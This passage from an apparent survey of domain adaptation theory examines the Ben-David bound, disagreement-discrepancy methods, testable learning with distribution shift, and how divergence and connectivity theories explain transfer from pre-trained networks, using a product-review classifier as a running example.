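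The replacement loss still worked better in practice. Marchant and colleagues reran Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments with both losses, and the replacement reached the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. On domain-adversarial networks, the bound failed 13 times with the original loss and 6 times with the replacement.

A larger discrepancy also raises the bound, which can make the bound useless. In a further experiment with new networks, a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, had an error of 0.33 on images with altered contrast. The original loss gave a bound of 0.94, and the replacement loss gave a bound of 1, which is true of any classifier because the error can't exceed 1.

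The two papers disagree about calibration, which is how often the bound fails compared with the permitted rate $\delta$. Rosenfeld and Garg report a failure rate at or below $\delta$ across a range of values of $\delta$. Marchant and colleagues found that, with either loss, the bound failed more often than $\delta$ permits when $\delta$ was small. The original claim covers only networks trained without domain-adversarial methods, whereas the 130 combinations include domain-adversarial ones. If the new calibration results also include domain-adversarial networks, their failures could account for the excess at $\delta = 0.01$, since even 6 failures in 130 is a rate of 4.6%. Either way, $\delta$ allows only for unlucky samples, not for cases in which the assumption about the critic is false.

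Marchant and colleagues also deliberately broke the assumption by altering target images very slightly to widen the gap between the bound and the true error. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on a newer set of similar photographs, altering half of the images raised the error from 0.09 to 0.36. The bound was 0.20 with the original loss and 0.29 with the replacement, both below the true error.

### Using the overlap between domains

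Marchant and colleagues wanted critics with a larger discrepancy, to make the bound more reliable, whereas *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) tries to make the bound tighter by using less pessimistic critics. Mishra and Liu noticed that where the domains overlap, the training objective rewards the critic both for agreeing with $\hat h$ on source examples and for disagreeing with it on similar target examples. If the two densities are equal at some input, agreement and disagreement there give the same discrepancy, so the objective favours neither. In their experiments, the resulting critics disagreed with $\hat h$ more than necessary.

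The overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy (ODD) counts disagreement only outside the overlap between the domains. A domain classifier, trained first, estimates the probability that each target example comes from the target. The critic is then trained with each target example's disagreement loss multiplied by that probability, so an example equally likely to come from either domain counts half as much as one that is clearly from the target.

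The method also assumes that, within the overlap, the errors of $\hat h$ are no more probable under the target than under the source. This can fail even when the labelling rule is the same in both domains. Suppose source inputs are uniform on [0, 1], target inputs are uniform on [0.25, 0.75], the true threshold is 0.6 and the classifier uses 0.5. The classifier is wrong on inputs between 0.5 and 0.6, which make up 10% of the source but 20% of the target. The whole target lies in the overlap, so the ODD term cannot be above 0. The bound without its sampling term is therefore 0.1, but the true target error is 0.2. With the ordinary discrepancy, the bound is 0.35.

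Mishra and Liu also derive a version of DIS² for domains with different labelling rules, and it again contains λ. They set λ to 0 in their calculations, following Rosenfeld and Garg.

They tested ODD on ten of the same image benchmarks and on a collection of online comments. For critics on logits and networks trained without domain-adversarial methods, the mean error fell from 0.153 with DIS² to 0.119, but coverage fell from 98.9% to 93.4%. At $\delta = 0.01$, this means that the bound failed more than six times as often as it should have, although Mishra and Liu describe the excess failures as marginal and limited to a small range of $\delta$. On domain-adversarial networks, coverage was 73.3%, about the same as for DIS². In these tests, ODD was therefore a better predictor than DIS² but a weaker guarantee.

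### Learners that may refuse the target

DIS² and ODD produce a number for every target, even when their assumptions are false. A learner could instead refuse to predict when the target looks too different. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) makes this idea precise. The learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and either outputs a classifier or rejects the whole target sample.

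If the learner accepts, then with high probability the classifier's target error is at most a constant times λ, plus a small number $\epsilon$ chosen in advance. If the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, the learner must accept with high probability, so it cannot meet the guarantee by rejecting everything. The retailer would not have to assume that the divergence is small, because the learner tests the target inputs, but the retailer would still have to assume that λ is small. If λ is 0, the guarantee limits the target error to $\epsilon$.

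The 2023 paper gives an efficient learner for halfspaces through the origin, which are linear classifiers with a threshold of 0. The source inputs must have mean 0, the same variance in every direction, and a log-concave distribution, such as the normal distribution. The learner fits a halfspace to the labelled source examples and accepts it only if the unlabelled target inputs pass a test.

*Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) extends this to classifiers that give label 1 only when several linear conditions all hold. The source inputs must be normally distributed, and each label must make up at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of the source. Its algorithms compute a localised discrepancy, which resembles the term that lowered the bound from 0.6 to 0.1 in the threshold problem.

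These guarantees can require a lot of computation. Klivans and colleagues prove two lower bounds on running time for a broad family of algorithms that use the data only through averages. Without the condition on label frequencies, no such algorithm can learn even a single general halfspace in time polynomial in the number of features $d$ and $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. For the intersection of two general halfspaces, the time grows at least roughly as $d^{\log(1/\epsilon)}$ even with that condition, so no fixed power of $d$ is enough for every $\epsilon$.

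Another approach uses sandwiching polynomials, which *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) describes as central to this kind of learning. Two polynomials bound the classifier's output from below and above, and the average gap between them is small on the source. If the average of every product of a few features is nearly the same in both domains, the gap is also small on the target. But the number of products grows quickly, and BERT's 768 features give about 15 billion products of up to four features.

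The learner may also reject targets on which its classifier would have done well. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows this by running a learner on source data labelled entirely 1. If the learner accepts, every classifier in the class must give label 1 with nearly the same probability in both domains, so the H-divergence must be small. The learner would therefore reject a target that differs greatly from the source, even if the difference is harmless.

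A less drastic option is to refuse individual inputs. The retailer, for example, would pass doubtful reviews to a person. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) contrasts this approach, called PQ learning, with rejecting the whole sample. An existing PQ algorithm can handle extreme shifts, but it requires finding the classifier with the fewest training errors, which is NP-hard for linear classifiers.

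## What do the bound's terms say about a pre-trained network?

The Ben-David bound holds for a frozen network with a linear head, but it is vacuous at realistic sample sizes. With BERT's 768 features, the retailer would need about 330,000 unlabelled reviews from each department just to bring the sampling term down to 1. If a linear classifier can separate the departments perfectly, no amount of data makes the bound informative. Divergence has predicted how well pre-trained networks transfer with mixed success. Its correlation with target error or lost accuracy was above 0.9 in one controlled experiment, around 0.5 in a broad comparison on text, and below 0.2 across thousands of image classifiers.

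### A linear head on frozen features

Let $g$ be the frozen network, which turns a review $x$ into the 768 numbers $g(x)$. A linear head $h$ gives the review the label $h(g(x))$. The hypothesis class contains every combination of $g$ with a linear head. Each combination is a classifier that labels every review 0 or 1, so the 2010 theorem applies without change.

The source error is now the trained head's error on new book reviews. The divergence compares the departments in feature space by how often pairs of linear heads disagree on each department's reviews. λ is the lowest combined error that a single head can reach on both departments, so it is small only if one linear rule on the 768 features works well for both. Once the network is frozen, the divergence and λ are the same for every head the retailer could train.

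Pre-training can make λ smaller than it is with word counts. A linear classifier on counts of words and word pairs cannot easily classify "not at all sturdy" as a complaint, but BERT's features can reflect the whole phrase.

The theorem requires the features to be independent of the reviews used to compute the bound. Suppose the network saw the retailer's 1,600 labelled reviews during pre-training, and one of its features records their labels. A head that uses only this feature makes no training errors but may do no better than chance on new reviews. The VC argument does not cover this case, because it counts the ways linear heads can label a sample whose features were fixed in advance.

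The bound still holds if the network was pre-trained on other reviews from the same departments, as long as the reviews used to compute the bound are fresh draws. The retailer can also compare ten networks on the same sample and keep the best, if it divides $\delta$ by ten. With 5,500 unlabelled reviews per department, dividing $\delta$ by ten raises the sampling term by less than 0.001.

### The sampling term for 768 features

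With a VC dimension of 769 and $\delta = 0.05$, the sampling term in Theorem 2 is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{1538\,\log(2m') + \log 40}{m'}},$$

where $m'$ is the number of unlabelled reviews from each department. The table compares it with the same term for a larger text encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which has 8 billion weights and 4,096 features. Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026), in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, used this encoder in a study of frozen networks.

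| Unlabelled examples per domain | Sampling term, 768 features | Sampling term, 4,096 features |
|---|---|---|
| 5,500 | 6.45 | 14.89 |
| 100,000 | 1.73 | 4.00 |
| 330,000 | 1.00 | 2.31 |
| 1 million | 0.60 | 1.38 |
| 45 million | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The full Amazon collection has about 340,000 reviews across all departments, too few to provide 330,000 from each of two. Replacing the factor of 4 with 2, which the proof allows, lowers the requirement to about 73,000. With 5,500 unlabelled reviews per department and 1,600 labelled book reviews, the whole bound is at least 7.5, compared with 10.6 for word counts.

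The bound's VC dimension term is larger for an encoder with more features, although larger encoders usually transfer better. The VC dimension depends only on the number of features, not on how useful they are.

### When a linear classifier can separate the domains

More data shrinks the sampling term but not the divergence. Suppose some linear head labels every book review 1 and every kitchenware review 0. The class also contains a head that labels everything 0. These two heads disagree on every book review and on no kitchenware review, so half the HΔH-divergence is 1. The bound is then $\varepsilon_S(h) + 1 + \lambda$, which is at least 1 whatever the sample size.

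Imperfect separation is almost as damaging. If the best linear domain classifier has an error of $e$, half the divergence is at least $1 - 2e$. Suppose the retailer's head has a source error of 8%, and the retailer wants a guarantee of at most 15% error on kitchenware. Even with λ at 0 and unlimited data, the bound could give that guarantee only if the best linear domain classifier were wrong at least 46.5% of the time. Features that capture the meaning of a text would probably make the classifier far more accurate than that, since book reviews mention plots and kitchenware reviews mention pans.

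A classifier can transfer perfectly between two domains even when its features separate them. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab illustrate this with points in a plane in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*. In the retailer's case, if one feature measures sentiment and another records the department, a head that uses only sentiment makes no errors in either department. λ is then 0, but the bound is 1 because the department feature separates the domains.

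*Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui, 2026) raises a related problem with other adaptation bounds: their similarity measures can become infinite when the domains barely overlap. It concludes that existing domain adaptation theory is not enough to analyse the error of pre-trained models.

### The pre-training data

The bound compares two distributions, but a pre-trained network also depends on a third, the distribution of its pre-training data. This third distribution affects the bound only through $g$. If pre-training on financial news produces features on which one linear head has low error for both product reviews and company reports, λ will be small, but the theorem does not explain why pre-training had that effect.

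The retailer often does not know what the pre-training data contained. BERT's sources are public, but many later models come without a full list. Researchers who want to measure how far a target lies from the pre-training data therefore need a stand-in for that data. Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026) used the ImageNet photo collection as a stand-in for vision-language models, which take images as input and produce text, in *Inductive Visual Logic for Few-Shot Out-Of-Distribution Adaptation in VLMs*.

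A large pre-training collection may also contain data from the target domain, or even the test set. General text from the target domain may improve the features without affecting the theorem. But if the collection includes the test examples, the measured error may be lower than the error on new examples. Tran and colleagues point out that high accuracy on a public benchmark can then reflect memorisation rather than transfer. An experiment that compares divergence with this measured error would make large shifts look less harmful than they are.

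### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning breaks the condition that the features do not depend on the sample, because it adjusts $g$ to the labelled source reviews. One remedy is to let the hypothesis class contain every network that fine-tuning could produce. But even if the VC dimension of that class were only 110 million, one for each of BERT's weights, reducing the sampling term to 1 would take about 91 billion unlabelled reviews per department.

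Splitting the data is much less demanding. The retailer can fine-tune BERT on half of the book reviews, freeze it, and use the other half to fit a new linear head and compute the bound. Given the first half, the features are fixed, so the class of linear heads again has VC dimension 769. The split leaves less data for training and does not reduce the divergence, which may still be close to its maximum.

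The same care applies to unlabelled target data. *UDALM* uses the Ben-David bound to discuss features that a language model extracts, and treats the divergence as the distance between the source and target features. If training used the retailer's kitchenware reviews to shape the features, the retailer needs fresh ones to estimate the divergence. Fine-tuning also changes λ, which may be higher or lower than it was with the original frozen features.

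### Prompts and generated text

Many people now use a language model without training a head. They write an instruction such as "Is this review positive or negative?" and take the model's answer. This fits the theorem if every answer is one of two labels and the retailer fixes a list of prompts in advance, because each prompt then defines a classifier.

A set of 100 prompts has 4,950 pairs. With 5,500 unlabelled reviews from each department, Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error of half the divergence to 0.047. Covering every prompt of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 would raise this limit only to about 0.63, but nobody could search that many prompts for the pair whose disagreement changes most.

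Free text does not fit the binary set-up, because a summary of a review can be incomplete, misleading or badly written, and two different summaries can both be good. In *Euclid's Gift*, Lian, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by defining a hypothesis that equals 1 when the model answers a question correctly and 0 otherwise. They trained vision-language models on about 30,000 geometry problems to improve spatial reasoning, and used the bound without λ to argue for using geometry problems. They suggest that geometry covers so many spatial regularities that its divergence from other spatial tasks should be small.

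With this definition, calculating $h(x)$ requires the correct answer, so unlabelled questions are no longer enough to estimate the divergence. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe the divergence. It is also likely to be at its maximum, which it reaches if the class contains one model that answers everything correctly and another that solves every geometry problem but fails every spatial question. These two models agree on every source question and disagree on every target question.

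The training raised average accuracy on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning, from 36.6% to 41.8%. But the bound would have been vacuous with or without this improvement, so the improvement is not evidence that the divergence was small.

### Does divergence predict the loss of accuracy?

*Domain Divergences* (Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) compared 12 measures of divergence on 130 pairs of text domains. The tasks were labelling parts of speech, finding names of people and organisations, and classifying sentiment. The study used DistilBERT, a smaller, faster version of BERT, and correlated each measure with the drop in performance from source to target.

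| Measure | Parts of speech | Names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, rational quadratic kernel | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence of word frequencies | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

The proxy distance was fairly reliable across tasks, but a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only 29% of the variation in performance drops. For sentiment, comparing word frequencies worked better than any measure based on DistilBERT. The retailer could therefore use word frequencies to rank possible source departments without running a neural network.

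Kashyap and colleagues also found that many texts in one dataset were more similar to texts in another dataset than to others in their own, so a dataset may not correspond to a single domain. They warn that other differences, such as class frequencies, may then distort the correlations.

A later comparison suggests that divergence tracks performance drops more closely for sentiment than for most other tasks. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) reports correlations between Jensen–Shannon divergence and performance drops on seven tasks, including question answering and text generation. For fine-tuned models, the correlation with the drop from source performance was 0.43 for sentiment but between −0.02 and 0.09 for five of the other tasks. For models given only a few examples in the prompt, no correlation exceeded 0.26, whether the drop was measured from source performance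 or from the performance of a model trained on the target.

The drop from source performance depended much more on how hard the target was. For five of the seven tasks, the drop correlated at 0.86 or higher with the difference between source and target in-domain performance, which is measured by training and testing a model on the same domain. In the Ben-David bound, a target that is hard for every classifier raises λ but does not affect the divergence.

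Vedantam and colleagues tested the theory on about 12,000 image classifiers trained without target data. The images were rotated digits, photographs from four collections, and pictures in several styles, such as sketches and cartoons. The team estimated each term of the bound in the networks' feature spaces, then ranked the classifiers by various quantities and compared the rankings with the actual target errors.

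The bounds were loose because the divergence was large, while λ was usually small. The HΔH-divergence bound had a rank correlation of 0.509 with target error when it included λ, which requires target labels to compute, and 0.152 without it. The source error alone had a correlation of 0.712, so adding the divergence made the prediction much worse.

Adding the divergence to the source error raised the correlation slightly, from 0.712 to 0.772, when Vedantam and colleagues fitted the divergence's weight separately for each set of domains. But fitting the weight requires target errors from earlier models, and the fitted weight may not work for a new target. An alternative that needs no target labels is the entropy of a network's predictions on target images, which is high when the network spreads probability across many classes. Entropy alone had a correlation of 0.734.

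### More favourable tests

The best result comes from an experiment that closely matches the theorem's set-up. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on a frozen image network to recognise concepts such as "red" and "striped". They often had to learn a concept from one kind of image and recognise it in another, so they applied Theorem 2 to the change of domain.

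They created four sets of synthetic images with the same concepts. One set showed single objects, two showed several objects, and one showed abstract patterns. For each pair of sets, they trained a domain classifier on the frozen features to estimate the divergence, which had a correlation above 0.9 with the concept classifiers' error. The divergence can be estimated without concept labels from the target, so someone could use it to choose among several possible training sets.

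Four sets give at most 16 source-target pairs, though, and four of these pair a set with itself. The design also favours the divergence, because every concept has the same meaning in all four sets. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that λ is then negligible, but this also requires a linear head that can express the shared meaning on both sets.

Even here, the ranking was not perfect. The abstract patterns had the highest divergence from the other sets, but classifiers trained on them correctly identified 77% of the concepts in the single-object images. Classifiers trained on one of the two multi-object sets, which look more like the target, were right on only 70%.

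A larger test used CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) scored 33 target datasets by how unusual they were compared with ImageNet. The score correlated at −0.756 with performance after fine-tuning, so CLIP tended to do worse on more unusual datasets. The score averages an image measure with a measure based on the names of the target classes, and both were important for the prediction. Because it uses class names and is not an HΔH-divergence, the result supports the general idea of measuring distance more than it supports the specific term in the bound.

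Chen and colleagues found that a small distance between two datasets does not guarantee that a network's features separate the target's classes. They measured the distance between ImageNet and several target datasets as the maximum mean discrepancy in the features of a frozen image encoder. They also clustered each target's features and checked how well the clusters matched the correct labels. Images of Pokémon characters were close to ImageNet, but their clusters did not match the characters' types, such as fire or water.

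Chen and colleagues called a dataset distant if it failed either test. After fine-tuning on one labelled example per class, accuracy rose by an average of 18.6 percentage points on the near datasets and hardly at all on the distant ones. Changes on individual distant datasets ranged from a loss of 27.5 points to a gain of 36.9, so knowing that a dataset is distant does little to predict how accuracy on it will change. The second test also needs target labels, which the retailer does not have.

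### Feature overlap as an alternative

*Unified Structural Factors for Transfer Learning Generalization with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees* (Gao, 2026) proposes replacing the divergence with two quantities. The feature overlap rate is the average share of a target feature vector's squared length that lies in the subspace spanned by the source features. It is 1 if all the target features lie in that subspace. The effective task complexity is the entropy of the cluster sizes in the target features, which is highest when the clusters are equally large.

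For six pairs of language tasks, Gao fine-tuned BERT on one task and tested it on the other without further training. Gao ran a separate linear regression for each quantity to measure how much of the variation in target error it explained. The table gives Gao's results alongside the values from fitting a straight line to the six data points printed in the paper.

| Measure | Share explained, as reported | Share explained, from the six printed points |
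|---|---|---|
| Feature overlap rate | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Effective task complexity | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| KL divergence | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.09 | 0.92 |

In the printed data, the Wasserstein distance predicts target error almost as well as feature overlap does, which contradicts Gao's conclusion that the classical measures fail. Three of the four complexity values for two-label tasks also cannot be right. They are between 1.04 and 1.18, but Gao sets the number of clusters equal to the number of target labels, and the entropy with two clusters is at most 0.69, or 1 in bits.

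The tasks also fit the theory poorly. Two of the six pairs train on classifying one sentence as positive or negative, then test on identifying how two sentences are related. In two pairs, the target is a similarity score from 0 to 5, and the "error" is 1 minus a correlation.

Gao's bound on the target error is not a valid guarantee. Its proof replaces $\sqrt{1-F}$ with $1-F$, where $F$ is the overlap rate, and treats the result as an upper limit. But if $F$ is 0.75, $\sqrt{1-F}$ is 0.5 and $1-F$ is only 0.25. The bound also has no term for differences in the labelling rule. If the target has the same inputs as the source but every label is reversed, the overlap is 1, and a classifier with no source errors is wrong on the entire target. If there is also only one cluster, the complexity is 0 and Gao's bound would consist of the sampling term alone.

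### Does reducing the divergence help?

Tran and colleagues tested whether aligning the domains improves transfer from frozen text encoders. They did not measure the divergence, so their study cannot show whether it predicts error. They used three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, RoBERTa (a general-purpose encoder), and FinBERT (BERT further pre-trained on financial text).

They trained an adapter, a small network with about 6.3 million weights, on top of each encoder. The labelled data were about 72,000 restaurant and product reviews from Yelp and Amazon. The two targets were SST-2, which has 872 test sentences from film reviews, and a set of 93 sentences from financial news.

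Alignment made almost no difference for film reviews. Tran and colleagues compared training on source labels alone with five combinations of DANN, the maximum mean discrepancy and a contrastive loss, which gives source examples of the same class similar features. They measured performance by macro F1, which scores each class on both missed cases and false alarms, then averages over the classes. The best combination raised macro F1 by 0.003 and the worst lowered it by 0.028. Scores without adaptation were already between 0.86 and 0.93, so there was little room for improvement.

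The results on financial news varied much more:

| Training | Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | Qwen3, 4 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 0.309 | 0.632 | 0.421 | 0.902 |
| With DANN | 0.389 | 0.708 | 0.428 | 0.796 |
| With maximum mean discrepancy | 0.442 | 0.728 | 0.331 | 0.923 |
| With contrastive loss | 0.549 | 0.613 | 0.399 | 0.978 |
| With DANN and maximum mean discrepancy | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.412 | 0.891 |
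| With all three | 0.537 | 0.689 | 0.428 | 0.763 |

Alignment doubled the score of the smallest Qwen3 model, but DANN lowered FinBERT's score by 0.106. Tran and colleagues suggest that alignment helps when pre-training did not cover the target domain, but can erase useful information if it did. This would fit the theory of invariant features, in which reducing the divergence may raise λ.

This evidence is limited, however. By Hoeffding's inequality, an accuracy measured on 93 test sentences can have a sampling error of up to 0.14. Only the 8-billion-weight results are averaged over several runs. The alignment methods also trained on the test sentences, without their labels. If FinBERT's earlier training included sentences from this collection, its high score without adaptation would partly reflect memorisation.

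The lowest scores may arise because the adapter gives nearly every sentence the same label, which is a simpler explanation than missing information in the features. About 61% of the financial sentences are positive, so a classifier that labels everything negative would score 0.28, and one that labels everything positive would score 0.38. The smallest model's 0.309 lies between the two. If its adapter was giving nearly every sentence the same label, moving the threshold might have recovered much of the lost performance.

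The results for the 8-billion-weight encoder somewhat support this explanation. Its adapter scored 0.421 when trained on source labels alone. In a separate run, Tran and colleagues applied all three methods to film reviews first and financial news second, and the score was 0.944. The encoder was frozen, so both adapters used the same features. The error in the second run was 5.0% on Amazon reviews and 5.4% on financial news, which puts λ between these two domains at about 0.10 or less, apart from sampling error. The divergence and λ are defined over the whole class of adapters, so they are the same in both runs. The bound could therefore explain the difference only if the first adapter had also done badly on the source.

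## Which other theories explain transfer from pre-trained networks?

Three theories offer an explanation. Connectivity theory attributes transfer to similarities between examples of the same class in different domains. Caulking theory attributes it to how simple a correction the pre-trained network needs, and PAC-Bayes and compression theory to how little fine-tuning has to change the weights. None of them alone gives the retailer an upper bound on the kitchenware error without labelled kitchenware reviews.

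| Theory | Main assumption | What it proves | Gives a number? | Needs target labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Altering an image rarely changes both its class and its domain | A head trained on the source has a low target error | No | Only to check the assumption |
| Caulking | A simple network inserted into the pre-trained one gives nearly correct target predictions | The target error falls quickly as labelled target examples are added | No | Yes |
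| PAC-Bayes and compression | The pre-trained weights do not depend on the labelled sample | Low error on new data from the same distribution as the sample | Yes | Only for a bound on the target error |

### Connections between classes and domains

*Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) studies contrastive pre-training on unlabelled images from both domains, followed by training on labelled source images. Contrastive pre-training gives altered copies of the same image similar features. These alterations, called augmentations, include colour changes and crops that keep as little as 8% of the picture. A crop that shows only fur could come from several kinds of animal, and a photograph without its colours looks more like a sketch.

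The theory represents these resemblances as an augmentation graph. Its nodes are images, and the strength of the link between two images is the probability that augmentation produces both of them from the same original. Suppose there are four images: a clock and a butterfly, each as a sketch (the source) and as a photograph (the target). Let $\rho$ be the strength of an image's link to itself, $\alpha$ the strength between images of the same class in different domains, $\beta$ between images of different classes in the same domain, and $\gamma$ between images that differ in both class and domain.

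For a version of the contrastive loss that is easy to analyse, the learned features can be calculated exactly. They are the strongest patterns, or eigenvectors, in the table of link strengths:

| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | $\rho+\alpha+\beta+\gamma$ |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | $\rho+\beta-\alpha-\gamma$ |
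| Class | + | − | + | − | $\rho+\alpha-\beta-\gamma$ |
| Mixed | + | − | − | + | $\rho+\gamma-\alpha-\beta$ |

A network with three features has to leave out one of the four patterns, and it drops the weakest. If $\rho$ is 0.60, $\beta$ 0.20, $\alpha$ 0.15 and $\gamma$ 0.05, the patterns have strengths 1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and the network drops the mixed pattern. A head trained on the sketches can then separate clocks from butterflies only by the class pattern, which also classifies the photographs correctly. If $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ swap values, the class pattern is the weakest and the network drops it. The head then has to use the mixed pattern, which separates the sketches equally well but has its signs reversed for photographs, so the head gets every photograph wrong.

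Shen and colleagues require both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to be larger than $\gamma$ and smaller than $\rho$. When this condition holds, the features still contain the domain pattern, so a linear classifier can separate the domains perfectly. The Ben-David bound is then at least 1, although the target error in the example is 0.

Their Theorem 1 extends the result to $r$ classes with $n$ images per class in each domain, where links occur at random with these four probabilities. With high probability, the target error is at most of the order of

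$$\frac{\mathrm{poly}(r)}{\eta^4\,(\min\{\alpha,\beta\}-\gamma)^2\,n},$$

where $\eta$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights in the head and must be below $(\alpha-\gamma)/(8r\rho)$. With two classes and the link strengths above, and with the unknown constants set to 1, this falls below 1 only when $n$ is about 8.5 billion. The theorem therefore supports an explanation of transfer but not a guarantee. Shen and colleagues themselves call the set-up highly stylized.

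### Tests of the connectivity account

The experiments compared contrastive pre-training with DANN and with SENTRY, a self-training method. DomainNet contains pictures in several styles, such as photographs and sketches. In Living-17 and Entity-30, the two domains contain different subtypes of the same classes. The table gives target accuracy, using the better result where a method has two augmentation settings.

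| Data | Source labels only | Better of DANN and SENTRY | Contrastive pre-training | With unlabelled images from further domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, 12 pairs | 37.7% | 45.8% | 44.9% | 51.7% |
| Living-17 | 63.3% | 75.5% | 75.1% | 82.0% |
| Entity-30 | 52.7% | 58.9% | 62.0% | 65.9% |

Contrastive pre-training did about as well as methods designed for domain adaptation, without making the features of different domains alike. On DomainNet, a classifier identified an image's domain with an error of 8% from the contrastive features and 14% from DANN's. The directions that separated the domains were nearly at right angles to those that separated the classes, as the theory predicts.

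To estimate the link strengths, Shen and colleagues trained classifiers to tell two groups of augmented images apart, such as clock photographs and butterfly sketches, and used the classifiers' error rates as the strengths. On DomainNet, the strengths averaged 27% for $\alpha$, 33% for $\beta$ and 25% for $\gamma$, which narrowly meets the condition. They fitted the formula $(\alpha/\gamma)^{w_1}(\beta/\gamma)^{w_2}$ to the target accuracies of the 12 pairs, after adjusting for how hard each target was. With $w_1 = 14.9$ and $w_2 = 2.7$, the formula accounted for 78% of the variation, compared with an average of 21% for the methods without contrastive pre-training.

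Twelve pairs are a small sample for fitting a formula with two exponents. The groups are also defined by class, so the estimates require target labels, and the retailer could not use these estimates to predict the error on kitchenware.

An intervention on Living-17 gives better evidence that the links between domains cause transfer. The team pre-trained only on the images whose domain a classifier could identify most confidently, because these link the domains least. Target accuracy was 4 to 16 percentage points lower than after pre-training on random subsets of the same size.

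### A weaker condition, and a result that does not fit

In *Beyond Separability*, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2022) proved a similar result without random links and without requiring $\beta$ to exceed $\gamma$. The four-image example shows why this requirement may be unnecessary. If $\gamma$ lies between $\beta$ and $\alpha$, the network drops the domain pattern and keeps the class and mixed patterns. The head with the widest margin on the sketches uses both, but the class pattern is stronger, so the head labels each photograph correctly.

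The new theorem instead requires each target class to be linked much more strongly to the same class in the source than to any other (a factor of 8 is enough). Links between different groups of images must also be weak overall. The bound again contains unspecified constants, so it does not give a numerical limit on the error.

The proof uses a different kind of head, whose weights for each class are the average features of the source examples in that class. A second version multiplies these weights by the covariance matrix of the features, which emphasises the directions in which the features vary most. On Living-17, target accuracy was 54.7% with an ordinary linear head, 67.4% with the averages and 72.0% with the second version. On Entity-30, the figures were 46.4%, 62.3% and 65.1%.

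The head based on averages was less accurate on the source than the ordinary head. With fixed features, the Ben-David bound differs between linear heads only through their source error, so it would have been lower for the ordinary head, even though that head did worse on the target.

In *Connect Later*, Qu and Xie (2024) tested the original condition on two datasets where pre-training had very different effects. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals, and iWildCam contains photographs from wildlife cameras in different places. They measured performance by accuracy on Camelyon17 and by macro F1 on iWildCam.

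| Data | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Target performance without pre-training | With pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 0.160 | 0.198 | 0.152 | 65.2 | 91.4 |
| iWildCam | 0.116 | 0.071 | 0.076 | 30.4 | 31.2 |

Qu and Xie conclude that the results fit the theory, because iWildCam violates the condition that $\beta$ exceeds $\gamma$. But the violation is small, and the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\gamma$ predicts the opposite result. It is 1.5 for iWildCam, where pre-training hardly helped, and only 1.05 for Camelyon17. The formula fitted to DomainNet gives this ratio far more weight, so it would have ranked iWildCam first. HaoChen and colleagues' theorem cannot resolve this conflict, because neither ratio is close to 8.

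If the links are weak, a developer who knows how the domains differ can add some. For iWildCam, Qu and Xie pasted animals onto backgrounds from other cameras that had photographed the same species, then fine-tuned on the resulting pictures. For Camelyon17, they varied the colour of the tissue stain. Both methods improved on standard fine-tuning.

### When pre-training has not seen the target

The theorems assume that pre-training includes unlabelled target examples, but a general-purpose network may not have been trained on any. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a network is trained on only one domain and achieves the lowest possible contrastive loss. Its features give 0% accuracy on a second domain when augmentation is weak, and 100% when augmentation is strong enough to link the domains.

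Varied pre-training data can supply some of the missing links. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, on controlled mixtures of image styles. A version trained almost entirely on photographs classified 19.5% of sketches correctly. Adding other styles, such as clip art and paintings, raised this to 30.1%, although the training data still included no sketches from the benchmark. Training on sketches of the tested classes gave 44.3%.

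Extra variety did not help with Quickdraw, a collection of very simple drawings. Kempf and colleagues found that the network shared few internal features between these drawings and other images. Adding sketches of some classes slightly reduced accuracy on sketches of the remaining classes, from 30.1% to 28.1%, while adding sketches of classes outside the test raised it to 36.9%. The drop may have occurred because the network learned to treat being a sketch as evidence for the classes it had seen as sketches, which would be a harmful link between domain and class.

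*Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) uses the distance between the average features of each class in pre-training and in the later task. On corrupted images, larger distances were associated with lower accuracy, even when clusters of features were used in place of unknown pre-training classes. Calculating the averages for the later task still requires its labels.

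### Caulking

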